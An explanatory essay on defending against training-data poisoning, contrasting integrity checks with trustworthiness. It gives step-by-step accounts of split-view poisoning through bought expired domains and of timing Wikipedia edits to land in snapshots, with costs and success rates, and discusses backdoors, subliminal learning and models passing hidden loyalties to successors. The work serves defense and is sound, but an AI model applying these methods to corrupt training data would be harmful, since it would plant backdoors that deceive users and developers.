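# Integrity versus trustworthiness in defenses against training-data poisoning

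## What an integrity check proves and what it leaves open

Data poisoning means placing material in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts the attacks by aim. Some attackers want the model to do worse at everything, some want mistakes on a few chosen inputs, and others want a backdoor, which is behavior that the model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, appears.

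A defender against poisoning can check training data for two properties, integrity and trustworthiness. Data has integrity, in the narrow sense used here, if it is guaranteed to be identical to what it was at a stated reference moment. Data is trustworthy, or benign, if it contains nothing that anyone put there to make a model misbehave. Cryptography provides very strong tools for checking integrity that need little compute, but it provides none for checking trustworthiness. A poisoned file can pass every integrity check.

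### From a web page to a model

Suppose a programmer writes a tutorial on downloading files with Python and puts it on her own site. Her sample code includes `verify=True`, a setting that makes the program check that it has reached the genuine server. Some weeks later, the page is saved by a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and stores what it finds. A curator (whoever collects the data and publishes the dataset or its index) strips out the menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and adds the text to a large collection. A trainer, often a different organization, downloads the collection and uses it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a training program adjusts a language model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The tutorial changes those weights very slightly. If enough pages use the same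 setting, the model learns to use it too, and a user who asks for download code gets `verify=True`.

No one along this route reads the page carefully. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe how datasets grew from thousands of carefully chosen examples to billions of samples, too many for anyone to vet each one by hand. Developers accepted unvetted data because large models tolerate random errors well. But in earlier experiments that the paper cites, certain attacks worked with deliberate errors in as little as 0.001% of the data.

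Curators publish such collections as either snapshots or indexes. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, release snapshots, which give a trainer copies of what the curator saved. The image dataset LAION-5B is an index of five billion image addresses with captions, and each trainer downloads the pictures from those addresses. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage curators from distributing the pictures themselves. A trainer who works from an index gets whatever its addresses serve on the day of the download.

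### What each kind of proof establishes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, which Carlini and colleagues urged dataset maintainers to use, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A match therefore proves that two files are the same. This is useful only if the curator hashed the right file and the trainer obtains the hash by a route that the attacker does not control, since anyone who can replace both the file and the hash can make them match. Somebody also has to compare the hashes. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of two older face datasets that came with hashes, and found that only one script per dataset verified them.

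A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these bytes. The signer combines the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. An attacker who replaces both the file and its hash cannot sign the replacement without the private key. The recipient must still trust the signer to keep the key secret and to have had a good reason to approve the file. A signature is valid even if the signer wrote the file as an attack or never opened it.

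Encrypted connections protect against man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone alters data in transit. Over HTTPS, the two computers agree on secret keys and attach a check value to everything they send, so the receiver can detect and reject altered messages. The server also presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that whoever runs the server controls the domain name. These checks rely on the authority being honest, but they can succeed even if the site's operator is dishonest, because they show only that the page came unaltered from that domain's server. They do not protect data before it is sent or after it is received. Because a certificate confirms only current control of a domain, someone who buys a lapsed domain can get a valid certificate for it and then carry out split-view poisoning, which means changing what a web address serves after a dataset lists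 it and before a trainer downloads it.

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) ask developers to record a stable address and a time for each page of pretraining data and to log every filter and transformation. For model-generated text, they want the record to name the model. Each entry is a claim by a person or program, and a signature proves who made the claim but not that it is true. Accurate records are useful after an attack because a trainer who has found one bad page can use them to find everything else from the same source. Until someone finds a poisoned page, its record looks ordinary, with a true address, date and list of routine processing steps.

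A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. The operator usually hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single root value remains. Anyone who has kept an earlier root can demand a short proof that the current list extends the earlier one. Browsers and certificate authorities already rely on such logs, in a system called certificate transparency, to expose wrongly issued certificates. Carlini and colleagues propose a similar log for datasets, which would publish every address, caption and hash so that a compromised maintainer cannot give one client a different dataset from everyone else's. Nobody has to trust the operator, provided that independent people watch the log and compare what they see. They can establish that every client received the same list, but that list may still include poisoned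 pages.

### The page at t0, t1 and t2

The limits of all these tools depend on timing. Suppose an author writes a page at t0, a curator saves and hashes it at t1, and a trainer downloads it at t2. The reference moment is t1. The curator publishes h = H(x1), where H is the hash function and x1 is the page's content at t1. The trainer computes H(x2), where x2 is the content at t2, and keeps the page only if the result equals h. Because nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash, a match means that x2 = x1.

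A matching hash rules out only a lasting change between t1 and t2. It is no evidence about what someone put in the page at or before t1. To conclude that the page is benign at t2, the trainer must also assume that it was benign at t1. Carlini and colleagues explicitly build this assumption into their defense, in which the maintainer takes the hash "prior to any attack" and the maintainers, curators and downloaders are all honest. The assumption is reasonable for an index of images whose original contents somebody once saw and accepted, but much less reasonable for Common Crawl. They concede that Common Crawl has no trusted "golden" snapshot to compare against and no trusted curator who can pick out malicious edits, and that a page may legitimately change beyond recognition between visits.

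In the tutorial example, the programmer writes `verify=True` at t0, and the curator hashes the page and lists it in an index at t1. At t2 the trainer fetches the page from the programmer's site over an unencrypted connection, and a man in the middle changes `True` to `False`. The sample code still runs, but a program that contains it will accept an impostor's server as readily as the genuine one. The trainer discards the page because H(x2) differs from h, so he can stop the attack without knowing Python.

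Now let the programmer be the attacker. She writes `verify=False` at t0. The curator hashes that version at t1, the trainer downloads it at t2, the two hashes agree, and the page goes into the training data. The bytes that reach the trainer are the very bytes that he rejected a moment ago. Encryption would have delivered them faithfully. Had she signed the page, the signature would verify. (One such page would hardly shift a model, and a real attacker would publish many, or aim at a rarer trigger.)

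The timing of t1 matters as much as the identity of the attacker. A man in the middle who alters the page while the crawler is first fetching it succeeds, because the curator then hashes the altered copy. A vandal can also succeed by editing a Wikipedia article just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the edit before moderators remove it. This is called frontrunning poisoning. One remedy is to move t1 earlier. If authors signed their pages as they wrote them, t1 would coincide with t0, and network attackers and intruders on the author's server could no longer alter a page without failing the check. Signing would be hard to organize across the whole web, however, and no choice of t1 would detect poison written by the author.

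A failed match shows only that the content changed, not that it was poisoned. Most changes on the web are harmless, such as when an author corrects a spelling mistake or a site recompresses its images to save space. A trainer who discards every mismatch therefore loses a good deal of harmless data along with any poison.

### Why the bytes alone do not settle the matter

The curator can detect crude harmful material by inspecting the page at t1, and content filters catch some of it. But inspection cannot, in general, certify a page as benign, because whether the page will do harm depends on things that are not in it.

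Whether an example is poison depends partly on the rest of the data. In an image index, the caption stays fixed, and an attacker who takes over an address can change only the picture. A photograph of a dog is benign beside the caption "a dog" but may be poison beside a caption that names something else, and its hash is the same in both places. Repetition also matters. A backdoor attack of the kind Cinà and colleagues describe works because the model learns a strong correlation between the trigger and the label the attacker chose. A single odd pairing is noise that has little effect on a model. The correlation exists only across many examples, so an inspector who looks at them one at a time may find nothing worse than carelessness.

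Whether a file is harmful can also depend on the model trained on it. Banerjee and Aarne discuss subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model by training on innocuous data that the teacher generated and that has nothing to do with the trait. This happens only if both models derive from the same base model. The same file can therefore corrupt one model and leave another unaffected, and no one can tell which by examining the file alone. Banerjee and Aarne also point to inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the malicious behavior appears in the training data, and the model arrives at both by generalizing from what is there. They know of no technique that detects either effect.

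An integrity check also leaves open whether the data suits its later use. Setting `verify=False` is sensible advice for testing a program against a server on one's own desk but can be unsafe elsewhere. A large collection of malicious pages would poison a chatbot's training data, but an engineer would need one to train a detector. Carlini and colleagues encounter this problem when they consider trusting only image-caption pairs that recur on many independent websites. They note that any such scheme requires knowing how the trainer will process and combine the content.

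A matching hash doesn't show that a file is safe for a new use, even if the file was safe for the use it was approved for. Suppose an auditor correctly approves a file of model-generated text for training a model from a different family than the generator. Another team later uses the same file to train a model that shares the generator's base model. The hash still matches, but the file may harm the second model.

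### Three uses of the word "integrity"

Some of the disagreement about what hashing can do comes from writers using "integrity" to mean different things. The argument above uses the word in its narrow sense, in which data has integrity if it has not changed since a reference moment.

Banerjee and Aarne use "integrity" more broadly. They define training data integrity as freedom from unauthorized or secret modification, but also require that the data be high-quality and free from poisoning. The measures they list are mostly integrity measures in the narrow sense, such as periodic re-hashing, storage that nobody can overwrite, and approval by several people before anyone changes a dataset. They don't claim these measures are enough, and they treat filtering and other forms of data auditing as a separate line of defense. Still, using one word for both properties makes it easy to overestimate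 what re-hashing does. In the hypothetical attack that opens their report, foreign operatives learn how a company filters its data and then flood public code repositories with material that passes the filters. The operatives alter nothing that anyone had vouched for, so a hash of any of those repositories would match.

Their discussion of model weights stays closer to the narrow sense of integrity. They recommend signing checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and regularly comparing the running model with a reference hash, to guard against someone swapping a finished model for a poisoned one. They add that this comparison is much harder during training, because the weights change too often to have a stable hash.

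In machine-learning research the word names a class of attack effects. An attack is an integrity violation, as Cinà and colleagues set out the terms, if malicious activity evades detection without disturbing the system's normal operation. It is an availability violation if the system stops working properly for its legitimate users, and a privacy violation if the attacker extracts private information. This classification concerns the outcome, and whether anybody altered a file after t1 has no bearing on it. The three uses can give opposite verdicts on the same event:

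| Event | Unchanged since the reference moment? | Integrity as Banerjee and Aarne define it | Effect as Cinà and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author publishes poisoned pages, and the model acquires a hidden backdoor | Yes | Lost | Integrity violation |
| An intruder swaps files after hashing, and the model becomes useless | No | Lost | Availability violation |
| An intruder changes one word after hashing, with no effect on the model | No | Lost | None |

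From here on "integrity" has only the narrow meaning.

### The older background in computer security

The distinction between unchanged and harmless is much older than language models. Kenneth Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for the US Air Force, which wanted a computer that people with different security clearances could share. Biba focused on who may change information, whereas earlier models had dealt with who may read it. Starting from a dictionary definition, he concludes that integrity means adherence to a standard and implies nothing about the quality of that standard. He then assumes that some outside agency has already determined that the system behaves properly, and tries to protect it from that point on. Carlini and colleagues rely on the same assumption, the t1 premise, some forty-five years later.

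Biba also saw that an attacker can do harm without touching the target directly. His example of an indirect threat is "poison covertly placed in food", and the equivalent on a computer is a malicious routine that the victim runs in good faith. One of his answers, the low-water mark policy, gives every process and every file an integrity level. When a process reads a file, its level falls to the file's level if that is lower, and it can then write only to files at or below its own level. Biba proves that if information can pass from one file to another through a chain of reads and writes, the last file's level cannot be higher than the first's.

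A web crawler running under this policy drops to the level of an anonymous page as soon as it reads one, then passes that low level on to every file it writes and eventually to the model's weights. The low level seems to me a fair description of a web-trained model, but the policy doesn't help decide which pages to keep. The levels come from outside the system, from users' clearance and the damage that sabotage of a file could do, and applying the policy doesn't involve examining what a file contains. Biba himself thought the policy's behavior in practice "rather disagreeable", because processes keep losing the right to write to files they need.

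Ten years later David Clark and David Wilson argued, in "A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies" (1987), that military research had neglected what businesses want from a computer. They distinguish internal from external consistency. A warehouse's records are internally consistent if the totals add up, and externally consistent if the number in the ledger matches the number of crates on the floor. A computer can check the totals but has no way to count the crates, so Clark and Wilson rely on people for external consistency, and divide the work so that the clerk who orders the crates is not the one who confirms their arrival.

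A list of hashes gives internal consistency, meaning that the dataset agrees with its own index. Clark and Wilson also required a certified procedure to either convert material from outside, which they called unconstrained data, into valid data or reject it. A bank can write such a procedure because it knows what a valid payment looks like. No one has a comparable specification for a web page that is safe to train on, so the curator has no firm standard for certifying such a procedure.

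*Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989) records that 66 specialists met at NIST and failed to agree on a proposed definition of data integrity. They did agree on a list of policy aims, which includes internal consistency and correspondence with the real world as separate entries.

Ken Thompson illustrated the problem in his Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984). A compiler is the program that turns human-readable source code into something a machine can run. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserted a back door into the program that checks passwords at login, so that it accepted a password of his choosing. The second inserted both additions into any new copy of the compiler. He could then delete every trace from the source code, and compiling that clean source with the corrupted compiler would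 still produce a corrupted one. A hash or signature made at any later time would match the corrupted compiler, because it shows only that the file has not changed since the hash or signature was made.

Banerjee and Aarne worry that a compromised AI model could similarly pass a hidden loyalty to its successors, because developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote. The developer could hash that text as soon as a model wrote it and log which model it was, and both records would be correct even if the text carried the loyalty.

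## Expired image links and Wikipedia snapshots: one attack that hashing stops and one that it preserves

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and measured the damage. Carlini and colleagues studied how an outsider with little money and no inside contacts could get material into the data. They describe two methods. A hash of the originally listed content exposes split-view poisoning. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker's edit is already in the finished snapshot when it is hashed, so the edited snapshot passes the check.

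### Buying the addresses behind a dataset

The pictures in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, so the German non-profit LAION publishes only a table of their web addresses and captions. The table stays the same after publication, but the pictures at those addresses can change at any time. People treat the whole dataset as fixed because the table is. Carlini and colleagues compare this mistake to confusing a pointer that cannot change with a pointer to data that cannot change in the programming language C.

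Registrars lease out web domains, and if a holder stops paying, anyone else can take over the lease. The new holder decides what the server returns at every old address under that name. He can also get a valid certificate, as Carlini and colleagues did for the expired domains they bought. Attackers had long used lapsed domains for other purposes, such as serving malware from sites that once hosted widely used code libraries. An attacker who poisons a dataset this way doesn't need to know when anyone will download it, because every download after he takes over the domain fetches his pictures. He cannot alter the captions, which are in the index.

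To find out how much of this space was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domain names in ten datasets from two distant data centers, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. Names held by squatters, who buy domains to resell them, did not count. They then ranked the buyable domains by the number of pictures per dollar. Their results for six of the datasets were as follows, with the last two columns giving lower bounds:

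| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

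Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, and some of the first domains they visited had expired by the time they finished.

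The attack can also cost much less than $1,000. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

### Who was still downloading

Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. A laboratory that downloaded LAION-400M in 2021 and kept its copy is not affected by a domain bought in 2023. The attack therefore achieves little unless people keep using old indexes to download images, and because copies of the downloaded images circulate, it was not obvious that they did.

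Carlini and colleagues measured this by buying six expired domains per dataset, the three that had hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random. For twelve months from August 2022, their server logged every request to these domains and answered each request for a picture with an error message, so nothing from the domains entered anyone's dataset. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers unrelated to the datasets. The researchers counted the requests from one internet address as a download of a dataset if they covered at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if at least half of the address's requests were for those pictures. Many of the visitors who met these conditions requested the pictures in the same random order as the dataset's index, so they were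 almost certainly downloading the dataset.

By this count, more than 800 downloads were open to attack. The monthly rate is less certain than the total, because the paper gives the period as six months in one place, although the server ran for twelve. The count probably misses some downloads, since a trainer who split a download across several machines would have failed the test.

The billion-image indexes had fewer complete downloads than some smaller ones, because people mostly use subsets of them. Almost all the pictures in LAION-Aesthetics, for example, come from LAION-2B-en. Anyone who buys a domain listed in the parent index may therefore also control pictures in its subsets, even ones the buyer doesn't know exist.

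### A simulated attack and a search for real ones

Controlling 0.01% of the images would be of little use if the attacker also had to change their captions to match the poison. In earlier work on poisoning this kind of model, the attacker could also write the captions, and the dataset had only three million images. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack still worked on LAION-400M with the captions unchanged.

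The researchers attacked a version of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned pictures to turn images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. A user can then classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of many possible labels and choosing the closest. To attack the label "apple", for instance, the researchers found 1,000 captions containing that word whose pictures were on domains that were available to buy. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 pictures with one unrelated image, so the model was trained on that image paired with many captions about apples.

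They did this for ten labels. Their second goal was to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, treat harmless images as pornographic or otherwise unfit to show. For this, they paired each of ten harmless images with 1,000 captions that the LAION index marks as unsafe. The domains would have cost at most $1,000 for each goal. Each set of 1,000 pictures was 0.00025% of the dataset.

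The misclassification attack succeeded for six of the ten targets. The attack on the safety filter succeeded for more than 90% according to the body of the paper, and for 90% according to its appendix. Training such a model is expensive, so Carlini and colleagues ran all twenty attacks in a single training run, which makes these success rates rough. They are still strong evidence that fixed captions do not protect a dataset. An attacker can look for domains whose captions already contain the words he needs.

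The experiment's attack would be easier to stop than a careful one, because each set of 1,000 poisoned pictures consisted of identical copies. A trainer who removed exact duplicates after downloading would have kept only one picture from each set. A real attacker could make each copy slightly different, though the experiment did not test whether this would work equally well.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They had the original images for Conceptual Captions 3M, and comparing them with the current ones by visual similarity turned up one suspicious domain among those hosting more than ten images. It belonged to a squatter who returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing exact hashes flagged two more domains,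 but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse, renewed it and recompressed the images.

The researchers found no attack on LAION-400M either, but the evidence is weaker. Nobody had saved the original files, so they could compare only embeddings. By August 2022, about 183 million of the images had changed, on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The researchers examined a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, so they could have missed a small attack. The finding also covers only two datasets and the period before the paper made the method public.

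### Hashing each picture, and what it costs

The defense against split-view poisoning is to add a SHA-256 hash of each picture to the index and discard every picture that no longer matches its hash. Carlini and colleagues call this perfect protection against the attack, which is true if the maintainer hashed the right pictures and the trainer checks the hashes.

Hash checking also discards harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A trainer who kept only the matches would have had about a third of the original dataset, and most of the 1.8 million changed images he discarded would have been harmless ones that websites had resized or recompressed.

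How much this matters depends on the dataset. Just over half of the PubFig images that Carlini and colleagues could still download had changed, as had 29% of those in FaceScrub. They trained a classifier to identify people in the unchanged pictures, then tested it on the changed ones. It named the right person in 88% of the changed FaceScrub pictures, so discarding those would mostly have wasted good data. For PubFig the figure was only 47%. Some PubFig addresses now returned a placeholder image or a picture with a watermark over the face. Others returned the right picture at a different size, so the coordinates in the index no longer enclosed the face. A hash check on PubFig would therefore have removed many images that were useless for training, though no one had poisoned them.

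A perceptual hash is a more tolerant fingerprint, computed from a picture's general appearance, such as its broad pattern of light and dark. It stays the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes. They are good at telling ordinary changes from replacements, but an attacker can exploit their tolerance by adjusting the pixels of a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the original. No known perceptual hash offers security comparable to that of SHA-256.

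A perceptual hash might not stop an attacker even when it works as intended. It is designed to accept slightly altered copies of an image, and some older poisoning attacks altered training images so slightly that people could not see the difference. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defending against split-view poisoning without discarding so much good data will require a new idea.

### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

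At the time of the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub had cryptographic hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now include hashes: two versions of Conceptual Captions, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

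By default, *img2dataset* computes a SHA-256 hash of each picture but does not compare it with anything, according to the program's page on PyPI, the public catalog of Python software. The page recommends turning on the comparison for users who want to be "extra safe", but warns that some of the pictures it removes are still good. A trainer who follows the basic instructions thus has no protection from split-view poisoning, even if the dataset's maintainer supplied hashes.

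When the maintainer computes the hashes also matters. LAION (2024) reports that it computed the hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023, in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues. It had built the index from web crawls up to September 2022, so the hashes date from at least six months after the last crawl and much longer after the first ones. If LAION computed them from images it fetched after the original crawl, they cannot reveal whether an image was replaced between the crawl and the fetch, and any poisoned image from that period now has a valid hash.

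LAION says the hash functions are MD5 and SHA-1, whereas Carlini and colleagues say SHA-256. The difference does little to help an attacker who buys a domain after LAION has computed the hashes, because he would still have to match the hash of a picture he did not choose, which nobody can do in practice even with MD5. But cryptographers have known since 2004 how to construct two files with the same MD5 hash. An attacker who owned the site from the start could prepare a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same hash, show the curator the harmless one and later serve the poisoned one to trainers.

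LAION later used the hashes to find links to illegal images. In December 2023 a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew the dataset. Child-protection organizations then gave LAION lists of about 16 million hashes of known abuse images. LAION compared these with its own hashes and with the addresses, and removed 2,236 suspect links without opening any of them. The images were unchanged, so they would have passed an integrity check. LAION could recognize them as harmful only because people elsewhere had already examined and listed the same files, and a newly made poisoned picture would not be on any such list.

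The revised index, Re-LAION-5B, contains an address and a file hash for each image but no images, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. LAION argues that the hashes now keep unknown images out of any dataset assembled from the index, but this is true only if the trainer turns on the hash check. People still use the index. One part of it, LAION's collection of English captions with most sexual content removed, had 1,781 downloads on the hosting site Hugging Face in one month of 2026, though downloading the table does not show that anyone fetched the images.

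Other datasets published since 2023 differ in whether they include hashes. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion images. CommonPool's creators downloaded each picture and listed its SHA-256 hash with the note "Safeguard for data poisoning". That description is too broad, since the hash guards only against changes made after their download. The same limit applies to anyone who uses the index now, because every user must scrape the web to obtain the pictures, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. Carlini and colleagues list three link-based datasets from 2023 that appeared after the first version of their paper and had no cryptographic hashes: Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC and a version of MMC4.

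Practice is no more uniform in 2026. That year LAION released LAION-BVD, a collection of 1.3 billion video addresses drawn from Common Crawl. Its announcement lists the addresses, captions, metadata and training code, but no hashes of the videos, and LAION's *Dataset Versions* page describes the link-only editions simply as addresses with additional metadata. The omission matters less here than for a collection of pictures from small websites, because about 97% of the videos are on YouTube, and an attacker cannot wait for YouTube's domain to expire. Exact hashes would also be awkward to use because YouTube stores each video in several formats and may compress it again. LAION also offers clips and frames from some of the videos as files, which a trainer can use without fetching those videos from their original addresses.

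Integrity is much easier to provide when a curator can distribute the files. The Hugging Face page for *SolarWM-Data*, a 2026 video dataset, offers a catalog of checksums for verifying a complete copy. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which presents a small collection of photographs for detecting dog droppings, goes further and distributes the data by content address, so the name used to request a file is derived from its hash. Changing a file changes its name, which prevents a host from quietly substituting another version. The main purpose was to let other researchers confirm that they had the same data as the paper. Content addressing also rules out split-view poisoning, but only for a dataset small enough to host.

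### Racing the Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead releases regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps. Many language models have been trained on these dumps. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much broader collection of training text.

Anyone can put false or malicious text in a Wikipedia article, but volunteers and automated programs revert much of the vandalism within minutes. An edit made at a random time therefore has little chance of appearing in a snapshot. A frontrunning attacker has to work out when Wikipedia will copy the article. If he gets the timing right, the snapshot keeps his edit permanently.

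Wikipedia's method made the timing easy to predict. It began a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published live statistics on the progress. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers, at about the same speed every time. The whole process took nearly a day. If the program reached an article 7 hours and 40 minutes after the start of the last snapshot, it would reach it about 7 hours and 40 minutes after the start of the next. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, the predicted time for article i is

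t̂_i = t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev),

where t_0 is the start of the new snapshot, t_0,prev is the start of the previous one, and t_i,prev is the time at which the previous snapshot reached the article.

Wikipedia doesn't publish t_i,prev, but it publishes the exact time of every edit. If a snapshot contains an edit made at 10:00 and lacks one made at 18:00, the program must have copied the article between those times. Neighboring articles narrow the interval further, because the program copied them in order. It must have copied an article after the latest edit it captured in any earlier article of the block, and before the earliest edit it missed in any later one. Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line through these intervals. Their estimates were within 27 minutes of the true time on average, even in the worst case the intervals allowed. Projecting them forward to the next snapshot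 usually added at most about 30 minutes of error.

They next measured how long an attacker's edit would last. They studied existing edits, made between January 2021 and June 2022, because planting vandalism would have been unethical. They identified reversions by typical phrases in the editors' comments and assumed that each one undid the edit immediately before it. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but about 32% took more than an hour. An attacker who could time an edit to within an hour would therefore often succeed.

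### What the 6.5% estimate means

Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. An edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or if a moderator reverts it before then. The attacker must choose how far ahead of the predicted time to make the edits, and for each choice the share that gets through is the average, over all articles, of

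If the edit comes before the earliest possible snapshot time, the value is the chance that nobody has reverted it by the latest possible snapshot time. Otherwise, the value is 0.

The best choice gives 0.065. The calculation is pessimistic for the attacker, since it uses the earliest possible snapshot time to determine whether his edit came too late and the latest possible time to determine whether moderators had already reverted it. It also allows only one edit per article, although he could restore the text after each reversion.

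The estimate favors the attacker in two other ways. Carlini and colleagues chose the best timing after seeing the data, although they expect that an attacker could learn it from past snapshots. They also left out Wikipedia's limits on how fast users can edit and its bans on abusive IP addresses. Poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia this way would require trying to edit every article within about a day, which they think these measures would probably prevent.

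The 6.5% figure is more useful as a success rate for edits. Of 1,000 well-timed edits, at least 65 or so would reach the snapshot, and an attacker with a narrow target may not need more. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites the figure as a conservative estimate of how much of English Wikipedia is modifiable. The estimate is conservative about timing but not about how many edits one attacker could make.

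Another limitation of the data is that they include only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so the measured delays reflect vandalism that people could recognize. An edit designed to look reasonable might last much longer, and the attacker would then not need to time it carefully.

Smaller Wikipedias can be more vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so an attacker can predict the timing more closely. Multilingual datasets also tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained only on Wikipedia.

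All these numbers come from public records and simulation. The team made no edits to Wikipedia and reported the problem to researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, who acknowledged it before the paper came out.

### Why hashing the snapshot does not help

Suppose an attacker edits an article at 14:20, the snapshot program copies it at 14:35, and a moderator reverts the edit at 14:50. After the program has copied the last article, Wikipedia hashes the finished file and publishes the hash. A trainer downloads the file a month later, computes its hash and finds that the two match. The match correctly shows that the trainer has the file Wikipedia released, but that file contains the attacker's text.

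The hash also makes the poison harder to remove. If someone who runs a mirror of the dump notices the malicious edit and deletes it, the corrected file no longer matches the hash, and a careful trainer will reject it and use the poisoned original. A signature from Wikipedia would have the same effect. To fix this, Wikipedia would have to issue a new version with a new hash, and trainers who already have the old one would have to learn about the new version and replace their copies.

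If someone buys an expired domain and replaces an image, the hash protects the earlier image, which the curator has usually saved or at least seen. In the Wikipedia attack, the malicious edit is made before the snapshot is taken, so the snapshot holds no earlier copy of the article for the hash to protect.

### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues instead propose two changes to the snapshot timing. Both aim to require an attacker's edit to stay on the live page longer than moderators usually need to find it.

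Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. An attacker would then know when the snapshot began and ended but not when a given article would be copied, so he could be sure of success only if his edit survived the whole snapshot. Most vandalism on English Wikipedia is reverted quickly, but the slow cases raise its average lifetime to 2.5 hours. If the snapshot takes 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 10% chance of being copied, so random order protects about 90% of articles. This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to restore the text each time it is removed.

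The remaining 10% is not comparable to the 6.5% that an attacker could achieve with good timing, because the 6.5% is a lower bound built on pessimistic assumptions. A fairer comparison is with the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour, since an attacker can time an edit to within roughly an hour under the existing order. By that comparison, random order would cut the attacker's success by about two thirds.

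The other proposal is to delay the release. Wikipedia would copy every article as usual, hold the copy for a day or so, and then apply any reversions that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Wikipedia would have to accept late changes only from trusted moderators, since otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good material.

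Delaying the reference copy helps with Wikipedia but hurts with expired domains. The maintainer of an image index should hash each picture as early as possible, before its domain can change hands. A Wikipedia snapshot is better finalized late, after people have had time to read and correct the text. Hashing the corrected snapshot is then worthwhile because the hash protects moderated text.

Both proposals work only if moderators recognize the edit as malicious. Neither a random order nor a delay, however long, stops a change that nobody reverts. An attacker could choose obscure articles or a language with few active moderators. Carlini and colleagues also consider someone who makes a series of small changes that each look valid to a human reader but together influence a model. They do not claim that either proposal would stop this.

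### What the defenses take for granted

The defenses assume that maintainers, curators and downloaders are honest and that nobody has poisoned the index. Carlini and colleagues justify these assumptions by arguing that trainers already trust these parties, and that a defense relying on the same trust is the quickest to put in place.

The assumption about the index is a strong one, because an honest maintainer can publish a poisoned index without knowing it. The captions in CommonPool come from alt-text, the short description of a picture that a web page's creator writes for people who cannot see it. Anyone who publishes a page before the crawl can therefore choose both the picture and its caption. The hash defense applies only to the attacker whom Carlini and colleagues study, who arrives after the crawl and can change only the picture.

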